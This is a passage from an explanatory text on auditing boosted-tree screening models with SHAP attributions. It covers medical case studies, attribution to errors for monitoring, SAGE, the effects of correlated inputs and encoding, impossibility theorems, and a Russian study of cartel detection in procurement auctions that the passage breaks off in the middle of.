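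In screening, attributions for the flagged cases are also worth averaging separately. If investigators open 1% of the files, an average over the whole archive almost entirely describes how the model scores files that nobody opens.

### Three medical models

Many of the tools for combining attributions come from medicine. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, the published version of their 2019 paper, computed attributions for three sets of records:

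- 14,407 people whom a US health survey examined between 1971 and 1974, with 79 inputs. The model predicts the risk of death over the following twenty years.
- 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, with 333 inputs. The model predicts whether the kidneys will fail within four years.
- 147,000 hospital procedures, with 2,185 inputs. The model predicts how long the patient will spend in the operating room.

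Boosted trees predicted better than a linear model and a neural network on all three tasks. The lead was small for mortality, where the trees ranked pairs of people correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the linear model and 81.6% for the neural network. It was larger for procedures, where the trees explained 67% of the variation in duration, compared with 60% and 63%.

For mortality, a bar chart of mean absolute attributions ranks age first and sex second. The researchers place a summary plot beside it, with one row per input and one dot per person in each row. A dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour shows whether the person's value for that input is high or low. Dots pile up where many people have similar attributions. Unlike the bar chart, the plot shows whether high values of an input tend to raise or lower the risk. Being a man rather than a woman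 adds about 0.6 to the logarithm of the risk, roughly as much as seven more years of age.

Blood protein has a short bar in the chart. In the summary plot, most of its dots lie near zero, but a thin tail of dots for people with high values stretches far to the right. For those few people, blood protein is one of the most important inputs. Lundberg and colleagues explain that a bar combines the size of an effect with how common it is. They found such tails for many medical measurements, always toward higher risk, and remark that there are many ways to die abnormally early but few to live abnormally long.

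An input with a large effect can have a short bar if it is rarely present. Suppose a yes-or-no input adds a fixed amount *e* to the log-odds and is present in a share *p* of cases. Its attribution is *e*(1 − *p*) where it is present and −*ep* where it is absent, so its mean absolute attribution is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*e*. For R, *e* is 1 and *p* is one half, which gives 0.50. Suppose also that in 1% of tenders the same person wrote two of the competing bids, and that a further tree adds 4 to the log-odds of these tenders. This multiplies their odds by 55, yet the mean absolute attribution is only 0.08, less than a sixth of R's. The bar chart would put this input last, even though it may largely decide which files investigators open. Rare effects matter in medicine too, but the purpose of a screening model is to find rare cases, so an auditor should not rely on the bar chart alone.

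### Spread, pairs and clusters

A dependence plot shows how one input's attribution varies with its value. Each case is a point, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. The mortality model's plot for blood pressure bends upwards between 120 and 140, where doctors already knew that risk begins to rise. The points also spread vertically because people with the same reading can have different attributions. At a reading of 180, the attribution ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and is higher for younger people.

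The tender model has the same kind of spread. Tenders with two bidders get +0.90 for B if they also had a steep price cut and +0.15 if they did not. Interaction values remove the spread in this example by separating the effects of pairs of features from the rest. The pair's share of B's attribution is +0.60 for the first group and −0.15 for the second, and subtracting it leaves +0.30 for both. For tenders with more bidders, the same subtraction changes both −1.20 and −0.45 to −0.90.

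In the mortality model, the interaction of age and sex shows that the difference in risk between men and women is largest at about age 60. In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count raises the predicted risk more when the blood also contains a lot of urea nitrogen, a waste product. The researchers take this as support for the idea that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so the result is weaker evidence for it than if they had predicted it.

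Attributions can also be used to group cases by the reasons for their scores. They all have the units of the score, and inputs that barely affect the score have little effect on the clusters. Clustering on the raw inputs requires comparing years of age with units of cholesterol, and it doesn't account for which inputs matter for the outcome. Grouping people in the survey by their attributions produced clusters such as people with early high blood pressure, young people with signs of inflammation and underweight older people. An auditor of a screening model could sample flagged cases from each such cluster to cover the different kinds of reasons.

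### Attributing the error over time

All the attributions so far divide up the model's output. An auditor who has the outcomes can divide up the model's error instead. The value of a coalition is then the error when only the inputs in that coalition are known, and a negative attribution means that the input reduces the error.

Lundberg and colleagues used this to monitor the hospital model. They trained it on one year of data, ran it on the next three to simulate deployment, and plotted each input's attribution to the error over time. They introduced the first fault deliberately by swapping the codes of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the records. The swap had no visible effect on the model's overall error because only a small fraction of procedures took place in those rooms. But the attribution for the "room 6" input jumped from negative to positive when the swap began.

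Two more problems were already in the data. A spike for general anaesthesia appeared soon after the end of the training year. Lundberg and colleagues traced it to one hospital, where a broken link between two records had left the type of anaesthesia blank for a while. The other problem involved an input that marks a certain heart procedure. It reduced the error at first, then helped less and less, and by the end was making predictions worse. The data were correct, but the hospital had adopted faster catheters and brought in specialised staff, so the procedure took less time than it had in the training data.

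The method needs outcomes. A hospital knows how long every procedure took, but a competition authority learns the truth about few tenders, often years later. The authority could instead monitor the attributions to the score, which need no outcomes. According to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), monitoring products from Amazon and Google offer this and treat a change in attributions as a sign that performance may be falling. The paper warns that this sign can mislead, because a model may still perform well when an important input changes, and attributions themselves can become unreliable on unfamiliar data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares whole distributions of attributions and reports that this detects changes in synthetic data better than rival methods.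 A detected change is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the model has become worse.

### Other ways to rank inputs

The oldest ranking for trees is split gain, the total reduction in error from all the splits on an input. Training already calculates these reductions, so the ranking needs no extra computation. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among held-out cases and records how much the error grows. Lundberg and colleagues compared these measures in 2018 on the two small disease models described earlier, the second of which adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough. If equal numbers of patients reach each leaf and the labels match the leaves, the measures for cough are as follows, with gain and permutation importance in squared error.

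| Importance of cough | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Split gain | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 20 | 25 |

Cough matters more in the second model, yet its split gain falls because the second tree tests cough first, and a split near the top gets little credit for differences that appear only after a later split on fever. Split gain is also normally calculated on the training data, as the definition in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (2022) makes explicit, so an input that helps the trees fit noise can build up gain too.

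Ablation, which retrains the model without an input, has a different flaw. If two inputs carry the same information, removing either one doesn't increase the error, so both appear useless. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes to solve this with SAGE, a measure that applies the Shapley rule to the model's performance. The value of a coalition is the reduction in average error when the model has those inputs instead of none, so the inputs' SAGE values add up to the model's total improvement over a constant prediction.

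An input can have a high mean absolute attribution but a SAGE value at or below zero. Take tree 2 alone as a model with R as its only input. It gives repeat winners a 62% probability of rigging and everyone else 38%. If those are the true rates, using R reduces the log loss (a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities) from 0.693 to 0.663, so R's SAGE value is +0.030. If half the tenders in each group are rigged, using R increases the loss to 0.724, and its SAGE value is −0.031. R's mean absolute attribution is 0.50 in both cases because it measures only how far R moves the score. When an auditor finds this combination, the input is moving scores without improving them.

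To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of inputs and checked whether the summed importance of the inputs in each subset correlated with the model's performance. On German credit data, the correlation was 0.96 for both SAGE and permutation importance but only 0.26 for ablation. On data from a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, it was at least 0.97 for every measure they tried. They also corrupted the bank data, for example by recording the length of calls in seconds instead of minutes, and the SAGE value of the affected input changed visibly.

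SAGE still depends on a value function. If that function fills in unknown inputs conditionally on the known ones, SAGE can credit an input the model never uses, only because it is correlated with one the model does use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts this as a defect. Covert and colleagues think it may sometimes be desirable, although their own program ignores the correlations to save computation. SAGE also cannot reveal that an input leaks the label. The app store address in the malware detector improved performance on held-out apps from the same stores, so SAGE would have given it credit too.

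### When a small average justifies dropping an input

Analysts often use the ranking to discard inputs near the bottom, but a low rank doesn't prove to an auditor that the model ignores an input. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proved that a model can depend on an input even when its average attribution is exactly zero. Their counterexample is a function on a ring, but a smaller one is possible with whole numbers.

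Suppose a model has two inputs, X and Y, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. In real data, (X, Y) is always (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and these four cases are equally common. The model outputs X if at least one input is 0, as in every real case, and −3X if neither is.

The baseline is 0, and the case (1, 0) has an output of 1. If X becomes known first, the half of the background cases with Y = 0 give an output of 1, and the half with Y = 1 or −1 give −3. The average is −1, so X contributes −1. If Y becomes known first, the average stays at 0, and X then contributes +1. The attribution of X is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0, and the attribution of Y is 1. The case (−1, 0) is the same with the signs reversed, and in the other two cases every contribution is 0. X thus has a mean absolute attribution of 0, although the output equals X in every real case.

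This happens because interventional attribution mixes values from different cases and so runs the model on combinations that never occur, where its outputs can be anything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose including those combinations in the average. The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, which breaks the links between inputs, and then averages the attributions for the shuffled cases. They prove that an input has zero attribution for every combination that shuffling can produce if and only if the output does not depend on that input across those combinations. In the example, X gets −2 for the combination (1, 1), which shows that the output depends on X.

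Their theorem limits how much the model can depend on an input whose average attribution is small but not zero. Suppose the model has *d* inputs and its output lies between 0 and 1. If an input's mean absolute attribution on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that does not use the input matches the model with a mean squared difference below *d*²ε on such data.

The limit is strict in practice. With 30 inputs, *d*² is 900, so guaranteeing a mean squared difference of 0.01, or a typical difference of ten percentage points, requires an average attribution of about 0.001 percentage points. The theorem also limits only the average difference, so a few scores can still change a lot, and in screening those may be the flagged cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating inputs. They aimed to find out when a widely used practice is sound.

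### How firm the ranking is

A ranking also depends on which cases are averaged. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) reviewed recent papers and found that many picked a few "important" inputs by looking at plots, without testing whether the differences were significant.

Resampling, or bootstrapping, is the simplest test. An analyst draws 100 tenders at random from the 100 in the archive, allowing repeats, and recalculates the averages, then repeats the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. For B it runs from about 0.53 to 0.67, while R is always exactly 0.50, so B's second place is fairly safe. With only 25 tenders in the same proportions, B's interval would widen to between 0.47 and 0.73, and the order of B and R would be in doubt. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) presents tests for the ranking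 itself, which check whether the top few inputs, and their order, are correct with a chosen probability.

These intervals assume a fixed model and fixed background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) names three sources of variation: the sampling of coalitions, the choice of background cases and the training of the model. TreeSHAP eliminates the first because it computes Shapley values exactly. An analyst can measure the second by drawing new background cases, and the third by retraining the model on resampled data, which takes far more computation. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes intervals that need no retraining as a substitute that takes less computation, and compares them with the variation across 100 retrained models.

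The right interval depends on the claim. If an authority already uses a particular model and the auditor wants to know what it relies on, resampling the cases and the background data is enough, because other models that training might have produced are irrelevant. A claim that price cuts matter for predicting collusion in general must also account for errors in the fitted model. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, show that putting a fitted model into the formula and averaging does not normally give valid intervals for such a claim. The model's errors carry over into the average and shrink too slowly as the data grow, so the interval may be narrow and centred on the wrong value. The paper's estimator corrects for this and smooths the absolute value near zero, where its sharp corner makes the usual mathematics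 fail.

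## Why the same model can receive different attributions

In the tender example, the steep price cut received 2.175 under path-dependent attribution and 1.8 under interventional attribution. Such differences can come from how a program stores the model, which cases an analyst uses for comparison, or how the inputs are coded.

### The same function stored as another tree

Tree 1 of the invented model tests the price cut (C) first and then, if the cut is steep, the number of bidders (B). A tree that tests B first can apply the same rule and give every tender the same score. If there are only two bidders, the new tree outputs 3 for a steep cut and −1 otherwise. If there are more, it outputs 0 for a steep cut and −1 otherwise.

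But the training counts at the forks are different. The fork on B now sends 50 of the 100 tenders each way, and 30 of the 50 with two bidders had a steep price cut. This tree's path-dependent calculation for the tender with C = B = 1 changes as follows.

| Known inputs | C tested first | B tested first |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| C and B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
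| **Attribution of C** | 2.175 | 1.4 |
| **Attribution of B** | 0.525 | 1.3 |

The price cut's attribution was four times that of the number of bidders, and now it is barely larger. Over the whole archive, B's mean absolute attribution rises from 0.53 to 0.85. Interventional attribution gives 1.8 and 0.9 for both trees, because it uses only the model's outputs.

The true conditional averages are 2.25 when only C is known and 1.4 when only B is known. Each tree produces the true conditional average for the input it tests first and the interventional value for the other.

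In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom and colleagues constructed two equivalent trees for which the ranking of the inputs changes too. Their model has two inputs and outputs 1 in 27% of cases, compared with an average output of 1.74. For these cases, path-dependent attribution divides the difference of −0.74 into −0.49 for the first input and −0.25 for the second in one tree, but −0.29 and −0.45 in the other. They chose the numbers so that both trees score almost equally on the usual criteria for picking a split, so training could plausibly produce either.

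*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two trees with identical predictions in which the same input has a positive path-dependent attribution in one tree and a negative one in the other. An auditor checking whether that input raises or lowers the score would get opposite answers depending on the tree.

Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent values generally approach neither the interventional nor the conditional values as the training set grows. They favour interventional attribution with a large background sample, because the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. CatBoost, a boosting program, builds trees that use the same test at every fork on a level. The counts stored in these trees are enough to calculate interventional values using the entire training set, without sampling. For a model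 with 1,000 trees fitted to ten million cases, preparing the look-up tables for this calculation took 51 seconds, and explaining 100 cases then took 0.07 seconds.

Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that path-dependent attribution can produce different attributions for equivalent trees. The method is still widely used because it is fast, and XGBoost's built-in attribution function uses it.

### Correlated inputs

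When inputs are correlated, interventional attribution runs the model on rare or impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old benefit claimant with thirty years of employment.

Conditional attribution avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs, but it can credit an input the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that outputs its first input. The second input is an exact copy of the first, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional attribution gives each input 0.25, because knowing either one is enough to determine the output. Interventional attribution gives 0.5 to the input the model uses and nothing to the copy.

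Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional answer with a causal argument. They distinguish a property of the outside world from the number entered for it in a program. An analyst can enter a different number of bidders without changing the market or the other inputs. To measure an input's effect on the output, the analyst should therefore draw the other inputs from their usual distribution. This requires no theory of how prices and bidders affect each other in the market.

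Their experiments add less than their argument does. They tested both methods on linear models and took each input's coefficient times the input's distance from its average as the correct contribution. Interventional values were closer to this benchmark, but the formula is itself the interventional attribution for a linear model, so the test was almost certain to favor them.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in real data. They fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten inputs, but conditional attribution gave all seven non-zero values. They also point out that exact matches are scarce. If no other patient shares any of a patient's measurements, fixing any one input leaves only that patient in the data. All ten inputs then get the same attribution, however the model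 uses them. An analyst can accept near matches instead, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

The case for conditional values is strongest when the model is only a means to an end. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose and gives an example for each side.

- **Loans.** They fitted a model of default to data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods, and set the top inputs to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This again follows from the formula for linear models, but it is what a rejected applicant would want to know.
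- **Genes.** They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. The aim was to find those genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of them. The type of model they used tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and conditional attribution spreads the credit back over the group.

Chen and colleagues fitted a mortality model that used waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI) as an input. Conditional attribution still gave BMI some of the credit. They consider this useful because it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers left out. However, an auditor can conclude only that the score carries information about the characteristic, not that the model was built to use it. Chen and colleagues note that correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

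Interventional values remain the natural choice for an auditor who wants to know which inputs move the score. Conditional values may help with proxies, but *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that they require conditional averages that are difficult to estimate. It describes the debate over when to use each kind as still open.

Sometimes an auditor can avoid the choice by treating correlated inputs as a group. In the tender example, the interventional method, the conditional method and both versions of the path-dependent method give C and B a combined 2.7, and differ only in how they split it. Filom and colleagues discuss the Owen value, which divides the score among groups of inputs and then divides each group's share among its members. Reporting only the group's share doesn't show which member matters more, but the methods disagree on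 that here.

### Asking what causes what

Inputs can be correlated for several reasons, and neither method takes into account which one applies. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that interventional attribution captures only direct effects and so undervalues root causes that act through other inputs. It proposes modeling what would happen if an input were set in the real world and the change spread to whatever that input influences. For the tender with C = B = 1, the result then depends on why B and C are correlated.

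| Assumed cause of the correlation | C | B |
|---|---|---|
| Steep price cuts affect the number of bidders | 2.175 | 0.525 |
| The number of bidders affects price cuts | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| A third factor affects both | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The first two rows match the path-dependent results for the two trees. In this small model, path-dependent attribution in effect treats the order of the forks as the order of causes, although training sets that order only to reduce error. The third row is the interventional result, which would be right if, for example, an agreement among the firms explained both the price cut and the lack of other bidders.

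*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) applies the causal approach to the real outcome instead of the model's score. The value of a coalition of variables is the expected outcome if someone set them to their observed values. Calculating it requires a causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which) and estimates of those influences.

The graph also reduces the computation. If one variable affects the outcome only through another, setting the first has no further effect once the second is set, so many coalitions have the same value. For *d* variables, the number of coalitions that differ in effect is between *d* and 2^*d*, and the running time grows in proportion to that number. Witter and colleagues also prove that checking only the *d* cases in which a single variable is set is enough to tell whether the data and the graph determine all the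 values.

Causal attribution suits policy questions better than screening. As Witter and colleagues note, it gives a value of zero to any variable that does not influence the outcome. But the signs that a screening model uses are mostly effects of the offence. Odd bids, for example, are a result of a cartel, not a cause of it. A causal attribution of the offence would therefore give the best evidence a value of zero.

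### The choice of background data

Interventional attribution also depends on which background cases are used, even when the sample is large enough to make random error negligible. The table shows tree 1's attributions for the same tender with three backgrounds.

| Background tenders | Their average output | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| The 50 with more than two bidders | −0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
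| The 50 with two bidders | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

B's attribution is zero in the last row because every tender in the comparison also has two bidders, so the number of bidders cannot explain why this one scores higher. Which row to use depends on the question. An investigator who already specialises in markets with few bidders may want the last row, while someone who has to explain why this tender stood out from the whole archive needs the first.

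Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which compares the case with a single reference case. An input that the model ignores always gets an attribution of zero, and the analyst does not have to estimate a distribution. The choice of reference still matters just as much, and it is not obvious what would count as a neutral tender.

### Ranges and categories

Developers also decide how to represent the model's inputs, such as whether to use exact ages or age ranges and whether to merge small categories. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how much these choices affect attributions. They used one data set of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They replaced exact age with ranges, retraining an XGBoost model and recalculating the attributions each time.

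The average attribution of age was smaller when age was grouped into fewer ranges. For some people, age moved as many as 20 places in the ranking of inputs. The data had only eight inputs, but a ranking could have more than 20 places because inputs such as race were split into a yes-or-no column for each category. For people whose most important input had been age, it often fell three to five places.

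Part of this change reflects a real difference in the model, because a model that receives only age ranges cannot treat a person of 31 differently from one of 39 in the same range, so age is less useful for its predictions. In another example, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave it. They divided age into 12 ranges and replaced one person's age with the median of its range. Age fell from first to fifth place in the explanation of that person's score. An auditor who saw only the second explanation would form a different view of the same model.

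Regrouping race had a similar effect. The average attribution of race fell whenever the researchers kept one group separate and merged all the others. Putting White people in the same category as Black or Asian people could reduce the attribution to nearly zero. The importance moved to other inputs, so a low attribution for a merged category does not show that the model treats the groups alike.

Using a separate column for each category can also split the attribution for one characteristic. If a medical model has one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", both can receive credit for a non-smoker's prediction. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the attributions of all the columns for a characteristic. Impossible cases can still affect the sum, because interventional attribution may combine one column from the person being explained with another from a background case, which can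 put someone in two categories at once. Owen values avoid this if the columns form a group, because the group's total equals the attribution the characteristic would have received as a single input.

### Inputs that correct other inputs

Suppressor variables, such as the patient's age in the blood pressure example, improve a model's predictions even though they are not associated with the outcome. A small example shows why their attributions look wrong.

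Suppose that rigging a tender raises the price one unit above normal and competition lowers it one unit below. Expensive fuel adds a unit, and cheap fuel takes one off. Half the tenders are rigged, and fuel is expensive half the time, regardless of rigging. Subtracting the effect of fuel from the price identifies every rigged tender, so the best model's score is price minus fuel.

| Tender | Price | Fuel | Score | Attribution of price | Attribution of fuel |
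|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged, expensive fuel | +2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Rigged, cheap fuel | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Clean, expensive fuel | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Clean, cheap fuel | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

Fuel and price have the same mean absolute attribution, 1, although the cost of fuel is not evidence of rigging by itself. In the second row, the whole score comes from cheap fuel. The reasoning behind this is sound because the price was normal when it should have been low, even if cheap fuel sounds ridiculous as evidence of a cartel.

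Conditional attribution doesn't remove the problem. In the second row, it gives each input half of the score. The effects of pairs of inputs wouldn't alert an auditor either, because the score is a plain difference and the interventional pair effects are all zero. Ablation is useful here because without fuel, no model could distinguish the second row from the third, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%. An auditor who finds an important input with no link to the offence should therefore check whether it corrects another input before calling it spurious.

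### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several theorems limit what anyone can learn from attributions, whichever value function they choose. Suppose the number of bidders is a model's only input, the average score is 0.5, and a tender with six bidders scores 2. The attribution must be 1.5, the difference between the tender's score and the average, whether a seventh bidder would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

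*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers every method, including Shapley values, whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline and which treats the parts of a simple sum separately. A user must decide between two hypotheses about the model from the attributions for one case, for example whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no decision rule can guarantee better results than random guessing. The attributions also depend on how the model treats background cases far from the one being explained, and a flexible model can combine any behaviour there with any behaviour close to that case.

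The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class. It does not apply to linear models, for which attributions do show the effect of each input, or to inputs with only a few possible values, such as the yes-or-no inputs in the tender model. Its assumption about rich models is designed for neural networks, which can reproduce connected straight-line segments exactly. Boosted trees produce steps and can only approximate such lines, but the example with six bidders works just as well with steps.

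A positive attribution means that the input's value raises this score relative to the background, on average over the orders. The main consequence for an auditor is that a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the value further would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. In a flip test, the auditor does this for many cases at once by changing one input in every case, holding the others fixed and comparing the scores.

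The theorem limits what a reader can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness (adding up to the difference from the baseline) and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly summarises it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.

Caraker and colleagues also cite Huang and Marques-Silva, who showed that SHAP can rank inputs wrongly in functions of yes-or-no inputs. This can happen even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose X and Y are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If X = 0, the model outputs 0 regardless of Y. If X = 1, it outputs 1 when Y = 1 and −3 when Y = 0. For the case X = 0, Y = 1, X alone determines the output, yet the Shapley value of X is 0 and that of Y is 0.5.

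The calculation correctly gives X a Shapley value of zero. The average output is −0.5, and knowing that X = 0 raises the expected output by 0.5 if Y is unknown but lowers it by 0.5 if Y is already known to be 1, so X's contributions cancel. Shapley values are meant to divide the difference between a prediction and the average output among the inputs, not to identify the inputs that guarantee a result. They therefore don't justify an audit report that lists Y as the reason for the score.

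*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds to Bilodeau and colleagues with its own impossibility theorem, which needs only one group of correlated inputs and very simple functions. It also shows that when inputs are correlated, attributions to groups of inputs can succeed where attributions to single inputs fail.

Caraker and colleagues proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in a definite order. If two equally good models rank the same pair of inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same must contradict one of them. Boosting makes this worse because whichever input of a correlated pair the first tree picks tends to keep most of the credit. In their idealised calculation, that input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation, or about five times as much at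 a correlation of 0.9. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models. In their tests, the averaged attributions reversed the order of a pair of inputs less than 1% of the time, but interchangeable inputs remain tied. Averaging matters for general claims about what predicts an offence, but not for an audit of one model already in use.

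### What a report has to state

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish them. To reproduce the attributions of a boosted screening model, another analyst would need at least:

- the saved model itself, since an equivalent model with different trees can give different path-dependent results;
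- the value function, the output scale (log-odds or probability), and the name and version of the software;
- the background cases, or the rule and random seed used to draw them;
- the encoding of the inputs, including the limits of any ranges, any merged categories, and whether the analyst added up the columns of one characteristic;
- the cases that the analyst explained or averaged;
- for any claim that goes beyond one fitted model, the number of retrained models and how much their rankings differed.

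The report should also name each group of strongly correlated inputs and give its total attribution. For the example tender, the interventional attributions in log-odds, with all 100 archived tenders as background, are 1.8 for the price cut, 0.9 for the number of bidders and 0.5 for the repeat winner. The first two inputs are correlated and together account for 2.7. Whoever controls the data or the encoding can influence these figures, so the auditor should control both.

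## Detecting cartels in procurement auctions

Firms that rig an auction coordinate their bids, which leaves patterns a boosted model can learn. To judge whether the model's attributions point to real signs of collusion, an auditor needs auctions where investigators have established what the firms did. A small Russian study set out beforehand how an honest firm should bid, then compared the attributions for two suspicious auctions with the case files. The match is good for one and doubtful for the other, and the study's twelve test auctions are too few to show how often the model would be right. Larger studies of other countries show that detectors do much worse on unfamiliar cartels.

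### How an honest firm should bid

Efimov (2024), in *Detecting collusion in procurement auctions*, studied Russian electronic auctions in which firms bid the price down. Each bid must lower the current price by between 0.5% and 5% of the starting price. Every firm can see the current price, and the latest bidder wins if nobody bids again within ten minutes.

Efimov argues that an honest firm should always make the smallest cut allowed. Suppose the starting price is 100 rubles, and one firm can afford to go down to 60 and its rival to 70. The rival has just bid 70.01, so any further cut by the firm wins. The firm earns 9.51 if it makes the smallest cut and wins at 69.51, but 5.01 if it makes the largest and wins at 65.01.

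A simulation of 100 firms supports the argument. Some firms always cut by 5%, some always by 0.5%, and some by a random amount in between. The program picks two firms, gives each a random cost, and lets them bid in turn until one would make a loss by going lower. The loser then adopts the winner's strategy with a probability equal to the winner's profit as a share of the starting price. After 20,000 auctions, the firms making the smallest cuts had taken over the population. They also took over when they began as 10% of it, and in a longer run when they began as 3%.

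Real firms might have honest reasons to cut faster that the simulation leaves out, since its bidding takes no time or effort and a large cut cannot scare a rival away. More importantly, none of the simulated firms collude, so the simulation does not show how a cartel bids. Efimov's method treats a departure from the smallest cut as suspicious, but a cartel that wants a high price has even more reason than an honest firm to cut as little as possible.

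Many Russian cartels kept prices close to the starting price. The Federal Antimonopoly Service found that three companies had refused to compete in 38 Moscow auctions, where prices fell by 0% to 2.5%. In a 2019 case, it found that two firms had colluded when bidding to restore ponds in a Moscow park. The winner's price was 0.5% below the starting price of 1.3 billion rubles, equal to one cut of the minimum size. Small cuts are therefore not evidence of honest bidding, even though the theory gives a reason to suspect large ones.

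### Forty auctions, twelve of them for testing

Efimov collected the bidding histories of 89,000 auctions held between 2016 and 2020, and the texts of more than 1,100 cartel cases. Only 20 of the auctions had a proven cartel. Efimov added 20 random auctions as honest examples and trained a gradient boosting model to tell the two groups apart.

The inputs are the first 11 bids, each as a share of the starting price. The auctions had between 1 and 234 bids, so Efimov shortened the longer histories and extended the shorter ones by repeating the last bid. He trained the model on 28 auctions, repeatedly splitting those 28 to choose its settings, and tested it on the other 12.

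Efimov reports that the model classified 91% of the test auctions correctly. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Classified as honest | Classified as cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Random auction | 5 | 0 |
| Proven cartel | 1 | 6 |

Getting 11 out of 12 right is better than guessing, since coin flips would do as well only about three times in a thousand. This supports Efimov's hypothesis, which was only that a model could beat random guessing. But the sample is too small to estimate the model's accuracy precisely, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 61.5% to 99.8%.

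The five honest auctions matter most for screening, but a model that wrongly flagged 10% of honest auctions would still classify all five correctly 59% of the time. At that error rate, if 1% of the 89,000 auctions were rigged and the model caught six out of every seven of those, it would flag about 760 rigged auctions and 8,800 honest ones, so only 8% of the flagged auctions would be rigged. Efimov suggests using such a model to check every tender instead of a sample. Proven collusion is much rarer than 1%. *Antidumping Measures in Russian Public Procurement* (BRACE Law Firm, 2025) cites official figures of 4,369 affected procurements in 2024, and Efimov puts the number of contracts in 2023 at about 2.4 million.

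The auctions labelled honest are random ones without a proven cartel, so some may be rigged. Efimov mentions an earlier study estimating that organisers leaked rivals' bids to a favoured firm in 9% of 600,000 auctions. This is a different offence, but if collusion were equally common, a random sample of 20 auctions would have an 85% chance of including at least one rigged auction. A model trained on such labels would learn to classify some cartels as honest, most likely those that barely lower the price.

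The proven cases are not a random sample of cartels, because a price that halves within a minute is easier to notice than one that hardly moves. Automated monitoring could reinforce this bias. FAS Russia opened a case about 23 tenders for security services in Moscow after its digital monitoring tools found signs of a cartel. If such tools search for particular patterns, future training data will contain more of those patterns, even if other kinds of collusion are more common.

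### The third bid and the battering ram

The model classified the first auction that Efimov explains as a cartel, the same conclusion the Moscow antimonopoly office had reached. The auction nevertheless looks competitive, since the price fell by half in about a minute, from around 15 million rubles to 7.5 million.

The attribution chart starts from a probability of 50%, as expected when half the examples are cartels. The first two bids each made the smallest cut, lowering the price to 99.5% and then 99% of the starting price. (Efimov gives the second as 95%, which must be a slip, because the text also describes it as a smallest cut and the next as a cut of 5%.) The third bid made the largest cut allowed, to 94%, and received an attribution of 25 percentage points towards a cartel.

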